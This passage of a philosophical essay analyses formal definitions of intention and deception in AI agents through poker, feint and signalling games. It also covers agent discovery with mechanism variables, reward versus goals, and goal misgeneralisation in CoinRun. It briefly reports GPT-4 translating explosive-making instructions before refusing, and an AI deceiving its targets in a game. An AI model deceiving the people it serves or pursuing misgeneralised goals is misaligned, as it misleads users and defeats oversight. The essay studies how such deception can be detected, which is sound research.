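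Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the app intends to bring about viewing while the user is asleep, because that is the best possible outcome. So an agent can intend something it cannot influence. The app does not intend the viewing while he is awake, even though this was its reason for choosing the video. The definition would have the same problem with a poker program. The program's biggest possible win may depend on a lucky deal, so under the definition it would intend only that win and none of the smaller pots it takes by bluffing.

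Ward and colleagues keep the idea of intending to affect a variable but apply it to outcomes in particular settings. A setting gives a value to every exogenous variable, so in poker each possible shuffle is a different setting. Let π be the agent's policy and π̂ a reference policy, one that it could have followed instead. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting *e* if

- the outcome belongs to a set of outcomes Y, which we hold fixed in chosen settings W, and *e* is one of the settings in which we fix this outcome;
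- π̂ would do at least as well as π if, in those settings, the outcomes in Y were the ones that π would have produced;
- no smaller choice of outcomes or settings would be enough.

With U for total utility, the middle condition is

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y as under π in the settings W]

This corrects the verdict on the app. When the user is awake, guaranteeing that he watches would let the app show him anything and do just as well, so the app intends him to watch. When he is asleep, the video would have run anyway, so guaranteeing it adds nothing and a minimal choice of settings leaves those cases out. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

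They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. In poker, such a path runs from the bet through the fold to the chips. The path doesn't establish intent by itself, because the agent's reasons also depend on the probabilities and on how much each outcome is worth.

Oddly, the definition implies that an agent intends an outcome only in comparison with a policy that would have done worse. Before we allowed for sleep in the example, the app could earn just as much by showing people what they liked as by showing them addictive videos. That alternative policy needs no guaranteed outcome to do as well, so the minimal set is empty and, by this comparison, the app intends nothing. This matters in games like poker, where a good strategy often mixes moves of equal value.

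Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own example of a student shows another oddity. She gains 10 units of utility from good grades and 10 from the job they lead to, and loses 1 by studying. If she were certain of the grades, she would also get the job and have no need to study. The minimal set therefore contains only the grades, so their definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job, even though it is half of what she is studying for. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment to the model, leaving the definition unchanged. Ward and colleagues use a similar minimality condition, so their definition needs the same kind of change to the model.

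### A feint game

This invented game shows how the calculation works for a simple deception. An attacker will strike in the south. He wins with probability 0.9 if the defender is in the north and 0.3 if the defender is in the south. Before striking, he can feint towards the north, which reduces his payoff by 0.1. He doesn't know which of ten equally likely defenders he is facing.

| Defenders out of ten | Without a feint | After a feint |
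|---|---|---|
| Five | North | North |
| Three | South | North |
| Two | South | South |

If he feints, eight of the ten defenders go north, and his expected utility is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.68

If he doesn't feint, only five go north, and he gets

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

The attacker therefore feints. If each defender were certain to go where he would have gone after a feint, even without one, the attacker could keep the payoff he loses by feinting and get 0.78 instead of 0.68. So moving the defenders was a reason for the feint.

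Minimality shows which defenders he intended to move. Five would have gone north anyway and two would never have gone, so guaranteeing what they do changes nothing. For each of the three swayed defenders, guaranteeing that he goes north adds 0.06 to the value of not feinting. With one guaranteed, not feinting is worth 0.66, which is too little, but with two it is worth 0.72, which is enough. Any two of the three therefore form a minimal set, and since each belongs to at least one such pair, the attacker intends to lure all three.

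The definition is less convincing if the attacker has another reason to send troops north. Suppose the troops also gather information worth 0.2 to him, whatever the defender does. Sending them is now worth 0.88. He would send them even if no defender could be fooled, because sending them would be worth 0.70 and keeping them back 0.60. He would also send them if the defenders' moves were guaranteed, because sending them would be worth 0.88 and keeping them back 0.78. If we only ask whether he would still send them, as we did with Bob and Alice's car, luring the defenders looks like a side effect.

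Ward and colleagues' definition gives a different answer. If only the information is guaranteed, keeping the troops back is worth 0.80, which is less than 0.88. We also have to guarantee the moves of at least two swayed defenders, so the attacker intends to lure them. This is the right answer if he is like the bomber, who wants both deaths. It is more doubtful if he foresaw the luring only as a welcome bonus, but the expected utilities are the same either way. For a program that values only winning, an opponent's mistake has value whenever it makes winning more likely. The definition may therefore count many such mistakes as intended, including some that we might prefer to call lucky side effects.

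### When does intended influence count as deception?

The attacker in the feint game intends to move the defenders, but a general who openly marched north to draw the enemy there might intend the same thing. Deception also requires a false belief. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a definition from earlier work by Ward and others. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

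- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes φ, and φ is false;
- S does not believe φ.

They use structural causal games, which put the decisions and utilities of several players into one causal model. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out the framework.

Sahbane and colleagues define belief by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ was false. Researchers can therefore check for beliefs without examining the agent's internal workings.

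A war game illustrates the definition. One player, the signaller, is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller knows which it is, but the other player, the target, does not. The signaller chooses whether to defend or retreat, and the target sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack. It also gets 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

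In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending. If it honestly retreated, the target would attack and the signaller would get only 1. But if the signaller knew the target would hold back anyway, it could retreat and get 3, so it intends the target to hold back. The target acts as though it had observed a strong signaller, and would have attacked if it had observed a weak one. The target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong, and the signaller has deceived it.

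The signaller would defend whichever type it was, so by the behavioural standard it has no belief about its own strength, even though it has observed that strength. The definition still applies because S only has to lack the false belief, just as Carson allowed that a deceiver need not believe his claim is false. This makes the definition easier to apply to programs, but "belief" here means something different from what it means in ordinary speech.

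The definition also separates deceived defenders from merely mistaken ones. Suppose every defender in the feint game would go south if he knew the attack was coming there. Then all eight who go north after the feint have a false belief about where the attack will come. The attacker deceives only three of them. The other five would have gone north without the feint, so he did not cause their decision.

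S must intend T's decision, but it doesn't have to intend the belief behind it. A program that represented only cards, bets and odds could therefore deceive its opponents without representing anything they believe. Someone who accepts Mahon's traditional definition could object that the deceiver must intend the false belief itself. The difference is important for poker programs because it is far easier to show that a program aims to make an opponent fold than to show that it aims to give the opponent a false belief.

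Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) had earlier tried, in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, to define an incentive to deceive without relying on belief or intention. Roughly, an agent S has this incentive if it influences a target T only because some fact is hidden from T, and if T would act differently on seeing that fact. In one of their examples, an AI system has an incentive to deceive a human as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions. A definition that requires intention excludes such cases.

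Sahbane and colleagues turned the newer definition into an automatic check and tried it on the war game and one other small game. Ordinary training produced deceptive policies in both games. When the researchers used the check to reject such policies during training, the agents learned the best honest policy instead. The check has to go through every possible setting, which is easy in these games but might be impossible in larger ones. Sahbane and colleagues suggest that checking a random sample might be enough.

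### Inferring intent from behaviour

These calculations require us to know what the agent believes and values, which we don't for most trained programs. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a definition that relies on observation. They represent an agent by a *policy oracle*, which specifies the policy the agent would adopt after each possible intervention. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if fixing that outcome leads it to adopt a different policy, subject to the same minimality conditions as before.

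We could test the attacker in the feint game by telling him that the defenders have orders to go where a feint would have drawn them, whether or not he feints. If he then stops feinting, he intended to lure them. We don't need to know how much he values winning or how much he loses by feinting.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree under two assumptions. The first is that the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises expected utility after every intervention. If such an agent switches from π to the reference policy π̂ once we fix certain outcomes, then π̂ must be at least as good as π in the new situation, which is what the subjective definition requires. The second is that the agent follows π instead of π̂ only when π is strictly better. Without this assumption, an optimal agent might keep following π out of indifference when fixing the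 outcomes makes the two policies equally good, and we would miss its intention.

Few real systems are robustly optimal, and without that assumption the behavioural test ascribes intent too readily. Ward and colleagues admit that it may ascribe intent to any system that adapts. If we hold a room at 20 degrees by some other means, its thermostat stops turning on the heating, so by this test the thermostat intended to warm the room. They reply that speaking of intent is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. That is reasonable, but the verdict then depends on both whether the system adapts and how well the rational-agent model fits it.

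Researchers tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, after telling it to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept trying when the user said "apple". According to the test, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana" and did not intend to make the user say "apple".

In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user repeated the request and added that he already knew how to make C-4. This change is poor evidence of what GPT-4 had been trying to do, because the added sentence may have done more than guarantee that the user had the knowledge. If that were all it did, the refusal would mean that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped once he claimed to know. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not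 have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case teaching him was unintentional. Or naming it may have made GPT-4 give more weight to being harmless, in which case the teaching may have been intentional.

The same thing could happen with a game-playing program. If a StarCraft program's opponent suddenly moved its army for no visible reason, the program might change its play only because it had never seen this in training. We might then wrongly conclude that it had intended its opponent to move. We could make the opposite mistake with a frozen policy, which will go on feinting if it can't observe the guarantee. We could retrain the program with the guarantee in place and see whether it still learned to feint. But then it is the program together with its training that adapts, so it isn't obvious that any intention this reveals belongs to the program.

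### Measuring intent by degrees

Other researchers have tried to measure how strongly an agent's behaviour points to a goal. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare an agent's policy with the policies that make some event most and least likely. Let P be the probability of the event under the agent's policy, and P_max and P_min the highest and lowest probabilities that any relevant policy could achieve. Their *intention quotient* is

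ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

A quotient near 1 means the agent did almost everything it could to make the event happen. The difference P_max − P_min is called the *scope of agency*. If it is small, the agent had little influence over the event, so a high quotient is weak evidence of intent.

In Cano Córdoba and colleagues' case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks its view. In the original scenario, the car's quotient was 0.73 but its scope of agency was only 0.18. They required a scope of at least 0.5, so they drew no conclusion. They then varied the road surface, the pedestrian's caution and the visibility. Across 21 scenarios, the average quotient was about 0.85 and the scope reached 0.5, which they treat as evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian. A second driving policy scored 0.14, indicating no such intention. A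 third scored 0.53, and its intention remained unclear even after 100 scenarios.

In the feint game, the defender goes north with probability 0.8 after a feint and 0.5 without one. The attacker's quotient is therefore 1, the highest possible, but his scope of agency is only 0.3, below the threshold that Cano Córdoba and colleagues used in their car example. More seriously, the quotient does not separate means from side effects. Bob's fire makes the destruction of Alice's car as likely as any policy could, so his quotient is 1 for destroying the car as well as for getting the insurance money. Telling them apart would require scenarios in which one could happen without the other. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim to find only incomplete evidence of intent, partly because they do not know what the agent believes. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses the same quotient for events described by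 logical formulas, and also gives little weight to cases where the agent has little influence.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's link between goals and prediction into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a given utility function, they consider every level of success an agent could achieve, and for each level take the most random policy that achieves it. They then find which of these policies best predicts the agent's actual behaviour, and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing.

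Their simplest example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best model assigns the mouse's actual move an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because their behaviour is equally predictable from the cheese's position. A mouse that moved at random would score 0.

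MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still played perfectly, because more policies would now succeed, so success was weaker evidence of aiming at the goal. When they instead used the measure to find the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it cared about those in particular.

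This approach has trouble distinguishing means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a final outcome only through certain intermediate ones, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcomes as towards the final one. In the feint game, the feint affects victory only through the defender's position. The attacker therefore scores as at least as goal-directed towards moving the defender as towards winning, though he cares about the defender's position only because he wants to win. The choice of variables matters too. With a flexible enough class of utility functions, any deterministic policy scores as perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so that score is uninformative. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that scores can change when the agent meets new situations, and suggest that studying its response to interventions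 might help to separate real goals from spurious ones.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition of intent but applies it to the design of an algorithm. An outcome is intentional if the designers chose the algorithm's architecture in order to cause it. This works well for deceptive reinforcement learning, where the designers reward the deception itself. It is less useful for an ordinary poker program, whose designers may not have thought about bluffing. We also could not learn from the designers' reasons whether the trained program had reasons of its own.

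## What changes when the reward objective is a variable in the model?

The designers of a poker program may never have thought about bluffing, but they did choose what its training would reward. The causal models described so far contain a game's payoffs and an agent that acts on them, but leave out this choice and the training that fitted the agent to the payoffs. If we add them, we can ask what the program would have learned under a different reward, as well as what it would do in a different situation. Including them affects whether we conclude that anything in the feint game intends to lure the defenders, and what we identify as having that intention.

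### Payoffs and reward functions

Putting the reward into a causal model can mean including the payoff from the agent's actions, such as the chips it wins in a hand of poker, or including the reward function, the rule that training uses to score the agent. The reward function shaped the policy during training, before the hand was played, and it affects the agent's bet only through that policy.

If a diagram of poker stops at the opponent's fold and leaves out the payoff, no path of arrows runs from the bet to a utility. Ward and colleagues prove that the program then intends nothing, however it plays. That conclusion comes from how the diagram is drawn, not from the program itself. They also prove that whenever a diagram has a path from a decision through an outcome to a utility, the agent intends the outcome under some equations and probabilities. Adding the chips won as a utility therefore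 makes it possible for the program to intend the fold.

Their behavioural test is whether the agent would adopt a different policy if an outcome were certain. We can pose this question even if the diagram stops at the fold and leaves out the payoff. But to answer it, we need to know how the policy would change, and a diagram of a single hand doesn't show that, with or without the chips. The policy has to be a variable too, with arrows into it from whatever it depends on.

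### Rules as variables

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds models of this kind. An ordinary causal model has a rule for each variable, such as the equation that turns a bet into a fold, and nothing in the model affects the rules. *Discovering Agents* gives each rule its own variable, called a mechanism variable. The agent's policy is the mechanism variable for its decision, and the reward function is the mechanism variable for its utility. An arrow from the reward function to the policy means that a different reward function would have led to a different policy.

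Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips the opposite way. It gets a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

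0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is only 0.30, so it goes right. If we start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse knows this, it will go left. It will also go left if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. The model therefore has arrows from the rule that places the cheese and the rule that makes the mouse slip to the mouse's policy.

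The mouse can respond to these changes only if it finds out about them. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining many trials. If we change the rule for every trial, the mouse can learn from its failures and adjust. If we let it finish learning and then move the cheese for one trial only, it goes right as before and probably misses the cheese. Hammond and colleagues, who use mechanism variables for games with several players, call changes that the agents know about when they settle on a policy pre-policy interventions, and changes they don't know about at that point post-policy interventions.

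The difference can be large. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and a firm's automated hiring system has data only on whether the worker went to university. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. Suppose we make the worker go to university after the hiring system has settled on its policy. The worker's expected payoff could then be as high as 3.5 or as low as −1.5, because the system might have settled on a policy that rejects graduates. But if the system's policy had taken the requirement into account from the start, it would have offered everyone a job, since a degree would no longer distinguish hard workers from lazy ones and the firm does better by hiring everyone than by hiring nobody. The worker's expected payoff would then have been 3.5.

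The mouse's rule for choosing a direction depends on the rule for the cheese. Most rules in nature don't depend on one another like this. Temperature falls with altitude according to the same physical law in a mountainous country as in a flat one. Causality researchers often assume that all the rules in a model are independent in this sense, but Kenton and colleagues point out that agents are an exception, and they use the exception to detect agents. If experiments show that a variable's rule changes when its consequences change, the variable is probably an agent's decision.

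Their method can also distinguish means from ends, which is difficult for measures based only on how well a goal predicts behaviour. If the mouse were just as likely to get the cheese wherever it ended up, it would stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Similarly, if the attacker in the feint game won with probability 0.6 wherever the defender was, a feint would be worth 0.5 and holding back 0.6, and he wouldn't feint however easy the defenders were to fool. So he cares where they go only because it affects whether he wins.

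### Three models of the feint

In the original feint game, a feint is worth 0.68 to the attacker and holding back is worth 0.60. Suppose a program has learned to play as the attacker, and we then make one of two changes. We either deduct 0.2 whenever it feints, on top of the existing 0.1 deduction, or guarantee that the defender will be in the north whatever the attacker does. How the program responds depends on whether we freeze or retrain it, and on whether it searches during play.

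| Situation | Feint | No feint | Frozen program | Retrained program | Program that searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 0.68 | 0.60 | Feints | Feints | Feints |
| Extra penalty of 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.60 | Feints | Stops | Stops if its search counts the penalty |
| Defender certain to be north | 0.80 | 0.90 | Feints | Stops | Stops if its search includes the guarantee |

A model of the frozen program alone treats the reward function as background. The program feints whenever it plays, and since it sees nothing of the defenders before it moves, neither change affects it. By the behavioural test, it doesn't intend to lure anyone. But by the calculation for the original feint game, the attacker intends to lure the three defenders who can be swayed, and we can repeat that calculation for the frozen program just by labelling its feint a decision and its payoff its utility. Using those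 labels assumes that the program feints for the sake of the payoff, and nothing in the model supports this.

In the model with retraining, the reward function and the rule that determines where the defenders go are both variables with arrows to the policy. Retraining with the penalty produces a program that holds back, because 0.48 is less than 0.60. Retraining with the guarantee does the same, because 0.80 is less than 0.90. We can now say that the program feints because feinting earns more reward, and that it earns more because of where the defenders go. But these are facts about the program together with its training, since retraining a copy of a program doesn't change the one that is already playing.

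The two changes test different things. Suppose, as in the earlier variant, that the troops also gather information worth 0.2. Sending them is then worth 0.88, or 0.68 with the extra penalty, so the retrained program still sends them. If we raise the penalty to 0.3, the value falls to 0.58 and the program stops. A large enough penalty will stop almost any behaviour, whatever the reason for it. So a penalty can show that the policy depends on the reward, but not that the move was worthwhile because it deceived the defenders. The guarantee is more informative. If the defender is certain to be north, sending the troops is worth 1.0 and holding them back 0.9, so the program still sends them. It stops only if we also guarantee the information, which raises the value of holding back to 1.1.

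A penalty can also be too small to stop the feint. Feinting gains the attacker 0.18 by moving the three swayed defenders and already loses him 0.1, so it remains worthwhile until the extra penalty reaches 0.08. An experimenter who deducted only 0.05 would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the feint didn't depend on the reward.

A program that searches at run time can respond without retraining. If its model of the game includes the guarantee, it compares 0.80 with 0.90 and holds back, much as Bob would leave his garage alone if the insurance money were coming anyway. A guarantee that arrives mid-match still counts as a pre-policy intervention because, as Hammond and colleagues note, the classification depends on the information agents have when they decide, not on the order of events.

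Whether the searching program responds to the penalty depends on the score its search uses. If the designers change the score used in training but not the one used in the search, the program will continue to feint. Many such programs also look only a few moves ahead and then rely on a learned estimate of their chances, which will still reflect the old scoring if it was learned before the change. So part of a searching program may not respond to the penalty, and we would have to find out which part produces the feint.

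### Complications with retraining

In practice, retraining can change more than the reward function, especially when the program learned by self-play. The attacker in the feint game always strikes in the south. If the defenders were learning too, they would eventually discover this and stay in the south whatever they saw. A feint would then be worth 0.2 and holding back 0.3, so the attacker would stop feinting even though the reward function was the same. To measure the effect of the reward function alone, we have to hold the defenders' policy fixed. Kenton and colleagues discover arrows in the same way, by changing one rule at a time while fixing all the others.

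Opponents also respond to a player's policy as a whole. A poker player with a reputation for bluffing gets more calls when his hand is strong, so a bluff can help him even when it fails. In a model with mechanism variables, this influence runs from his policy to his opponents' policies, and then to his chips. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents don't exploit this route. If a decision affects the agent's payoff only by this route, their procedure doesn't identify it as a decision, and they leave the problem for future work.

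They also assume that agents always choose the best policy and break ties consistently. Real training is less reliable. The difference between feinting and holding back is only 0.08, so two training runs with the same reward might produce different policies. Hammond and colleagues allow for agents that settle for a policy within some margin of the best, and an agent with a margin of 0.1 could settle for either one. An experimenter would therefore need to retrain several times with the original reward before drawing conclusions from results under a new one.

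In the feint game, the reward function depends only on what the designers decide. Elsewhere it can depend on the people the system influences, as Kenton and colleagues show with a recommender system. Researchers had proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that if the designers fitted the predictions to past users' clicks, the system could still be adapting to how it influences people, because the way people react to recommendations affects the predictions, which determine the reward, which shapes the policy. The ordinary diagram looks the same wherever the predictions come from, and only the arrows between the rules show the difference.

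The simulated robot that seemed to grasp a ball is similar because it earned its reward from reviewers who misjudged what they saw. In poker or StarCraft, the rules determine who has won regardless of what anyone believes, so an opponent's false belief can affect the reward only through the opponent's moves. This makes the games easier to model, since an experimenter can guarantee the opponent's moves without changing the belief.

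### Is a trained program an agent?

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is very good at stopping the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A thermostat isn't an agent either, because if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

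They draw the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. Most trained programs would follow a different policy only if somebody retrained them in a different environment, so the training process is an agent but the learned policy generally is not.

This is a stricter standard than the behavioural test for intent, which the thermostat passed because it stops heating a room that is already warm. The thermostat does this by detecting the temperature, without changing its rule for turning temperatures into actions. A frozen StarCraft program might also hold back its feint if it saw that the enemy army was already out of position. By the behavioural test, this looks like evidence that it had intended to move the army. But if armies began to react to feints by staying at home, the program might keep feinting. Guaranteeing an outcome that the program can see is therefore a weaker test than changing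 what its actions cause.

If the training process is the agent, we might say that it intends the deception. The frozen program would then resemble a false signpost, which misleads travellers long after the person who put it up has gone. But the same reasoning would apply to natural selection. If male fireflies stopped approaching the flashes of *Photuris* females, selection would eventually favour females that didn't waste energy on these flashes. The species and its evolution therefore adapt to the effects of the flash just as a program and its training adapt to the effects of a bluff. Yet the firefly is the standard example of deception without intention. Anyone who says that training intends the bluff has to explain why selection doesn't intend the flash, or accept that it does.

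Kenton and colleagues could accept this, because their standard for agency is low. They want to distinguish systematic from incidental influence, and they say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Selection does shape the flash systematically. But on this reading, being an agent in their sense shows only that the deception has a function, not that anything intends to deceive.

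### Programs that adapt during a game

The words "in general" allow exceptions, and the most important are programs that adapt while they play. Suppose the attacker meets the same defender for many rounds. His policy is to feint in the first round but not the second, and compare where the defender went. After that, he feints only if the feint changed the defender's move enough to make up for what he loses by feinting.

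| Defender | Value after feinting | Value after holding back | From round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes north | 0.80 | 0.90 | Holds back |
| Goes north only after a feint | 0.80 | 0.30 | Feints |
| Always goes south | 0.20 | 0.30 | Holds back |
| Goes south only after a feint | 0.20 | 0.90 | Holds back |

Even if the designers freeze this policy, it will still respond to how feints work in each match. If we fix the defender in the north before the match, the program detects this by the third round and stops feinting. It does so without retraining and without computing the consequences of its moves the way a searching program does.

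Whether the program is an agent depends on what we mean by its policy. If the policy is the whole rule that turns everything seen so far into the next move, it never changes, and the program is no more an agent than the thermostat. If each round has its own policy, the policy for the third round depends on what happened in the first two, and the program does adapt. Kenton and colleagues use the second definition to model a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. They start with a separate policy for each round, the later one depending on the earlier result, and then merge the rounds into a single model that identifies the algorithm as an agent.

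Treating each round separately also seems better for the feint, because we want to know why the program feinted in round five, and it did so because feinting had worked on this defender. We can't explain the frozen program's feints in the original game this way. But the adaptive program responds only to what it can observe. If the designers deducted 0.2 for each feint without showing it the score, it would keep feinting against the defenders who fell for it. So it adapts to its opponents but not to its reward function, and we could reasonably call it an agent only with respect to its opponents.

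Language models raise the same issue. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes close to being an adaptive agent because it adjusts to what its prompt says, although nobody retrains it between prompts. They concede that it is unclear how far the concepts of agent and policy apply to such a model. The case for treating GPT-4 as an agent is stronger than the case for the thermostat, since GPT-4 can respond to a very wide range of changes, including many that a user has only just described. The attacker's three-step routine falls between the two because it can detect one kind of change, using a method prepared in advance.

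### Is the choice of variables arbitrary?

The verdict on the adaptive program depended on whether we gave it one policy or several, and other verdicts depend on similar choices. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are correct or not. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and its aim is correct readings. If we leave out the blueprint, making the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out the readings instead, the blueprint is still a decision, but its aim is to produce a certain kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues accept all three descriptions and conclude that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the model includes.

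More worryingly, dividing a program into parts can hide what the whole program is trying to do. In a common form of training, a component called the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another called the actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. The critic is trying only to predict accurately, so if we model it as the sole agent, nothing in the diagram appears to be trying to obtain the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake, because the system as a whole clearly is trying to obtain it. The diagram should either show both components as agents or treat them as a single agent. A similar diagram of a bluffing program could hide the fact that it is trying to make the opponent fold, even though the program would play exactly as before.

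Our choice of variables still has to be defensible. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) argues that this choice is partly subjective, and that there may be no objectively right division into endogenous and exogenous variables. But once we have chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and experiments can check them. After a car crash, an engineer may blame the design of the road and a sociologist the pub nearby. Both can be right, because they are asking about different things. Even so, a lawyer who blames the brakes must be able to defend the model behind the claim, and the other side must know what would count as a fair objection.

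Philosophers call a model that meets such standards apt, and several of the standards bear on the reward objective. We should know how to measure each variable and intervene on it, a requirement that Kenton and colleagues extend to mechanism variables. The reward objective meets this requirement well, because the designers wrote it down and can change it and train again. The beliefs of a program's opponent meet it much less well, because we can seldom set a belief without changing what the opponent sees.

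The values of a variable should cover every possibility and exclude one another. Each value of the reward objective therefore has to be a complete scoring rule, such as a point for winning with nothing deducted for a feint, or a point for winning with 0.2 deducted for a feint. "Rewards winning" and "penalises feinting" can't be two of the values, because one reward function can do both.

Variables should also be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. Kenton and colleagues take this requirement from Halpern and Hitchcock. The reward objective and the policy satisfy it, since a program could in principle have any policy under any reward function, including a policy that scores terribly because the program was badly trained. The requirement would not be met if we replaced the reward objective with "the program's goal" and defined the goal as whatever best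 explains the program's behaviour. Changing the policy would then change the goal by definition, so an arrow from goal to policy would repeat the definition instead of representing a cause.

A model should include only possibilities worth taking seriously. Designers might really penalise feints, or train the program against defenders who ignore them, so comparisons with these alternatives are useful. Designers could also reward the program for losing, but that would change almost everything it does, including the feints, so we would learn nothing about what the feints were for.

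Halpern and Hitchcock also discuss whether a model is stable, meaning that adding more variables wouldn't overturn its verdicts. Adding the reward function to the model of the frozen program doesn't change the verdict that the feint causes three of the ten defenders to go north. But it overturns the verdict that there is no agent, because the larger model includes the training process. The smaller model is therefore enough to show that the program deceives people in the functional sense, but not that nothing adapted its behaviour in order to deceive them.

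Whether we should treat the reward objective as background depends on what we want to explain. When we ask what caused a forest fire, we normally take the oxygen in the air for granted. According to a legal account that Halpern and Hitchcock cite, it makes sense to name oxygen as the cause only if its presence was abnormal, as it might be in a laboratory that is supposed to keep it out. The reward objective is like the oxygen when we ask why a program feinted in this match but not in the last one, because the objective was the same in both. When we ask why the program feints at all, the objective is part of the answer, so the model has to include it as a variable.

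An arrow from the reward objective to the policy doesn't show that the trained program has that objective as its own goal. The designers can set the objective directly, but they can't set what the program aims at, if it aims at anything.

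## Does an agent trained to win have winning as its own goal?

A poker program rewarded for winning chips may not be trying to win them. If it is, its bluffs have a purpose, because they help it win chips. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the reward is only a number that a learning procedure uses to adjust the program. The program may come out of training pursuing something else, or nothing at all. Experiments with simple video games show that an agent can end up pursuing the wrong thing even when its designers rewarded exactly what they wanted.

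### What reward does to a program

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner compares training to eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led you there, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby or that seeing your friends will be fun. Few of these thoughts were about reward, so the experience makes you want pizza and company more, but does much less to make you pursue reward itself.

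Turner applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which presumably concerned rubbish. If the robot later works out that the button causes the reward, it still has no motive to press the button itself. Turner would call it a reward optimizer only if it reliably preferred getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward.

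Turner argues that training selects for programs that get high rewards, but just as strongly for anything that always goes with high rewards. If an agent earns a reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training favours agents that go to red things as much as it favours agents that want reward. Natural selection likewise favoured creatures that spread their genes without producing creatures that care mainly about doing so. Some theorems show that certain learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner says that if these theorems applied to people, your own brain could force you to become a drug addict, but he thinks they don't apply to realistic agents because such agents never try everything.

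His argument has limits, some of which he states himself. It covers only methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, without a model of the environment, and he expects that intelligent agents may also come to care about reward to a lesser degree. A simple training method might also produce a program that does its own planning. Language models, unlike a poker program that starts from nothing and plays against itself, are trained on text about reward before they are trained with rewards.

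For poker, Turner's argument proves less than its title suggests. It shows only that we can't infer what a program wants from what its designers rewarded. Turner's robot could care about clearing up rubbish without caring about reward, and a poker program could likewise care about chips without caring about its training score. Turner gives no reason to doubt that the program wants chips.

### The coin at the end of the level

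In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many different levels, always with the coin at the far right. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, getting past the obstacles as skilfully as before.

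This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward function correctly rewarded only the coin, but during training, going right had always led to the coin.

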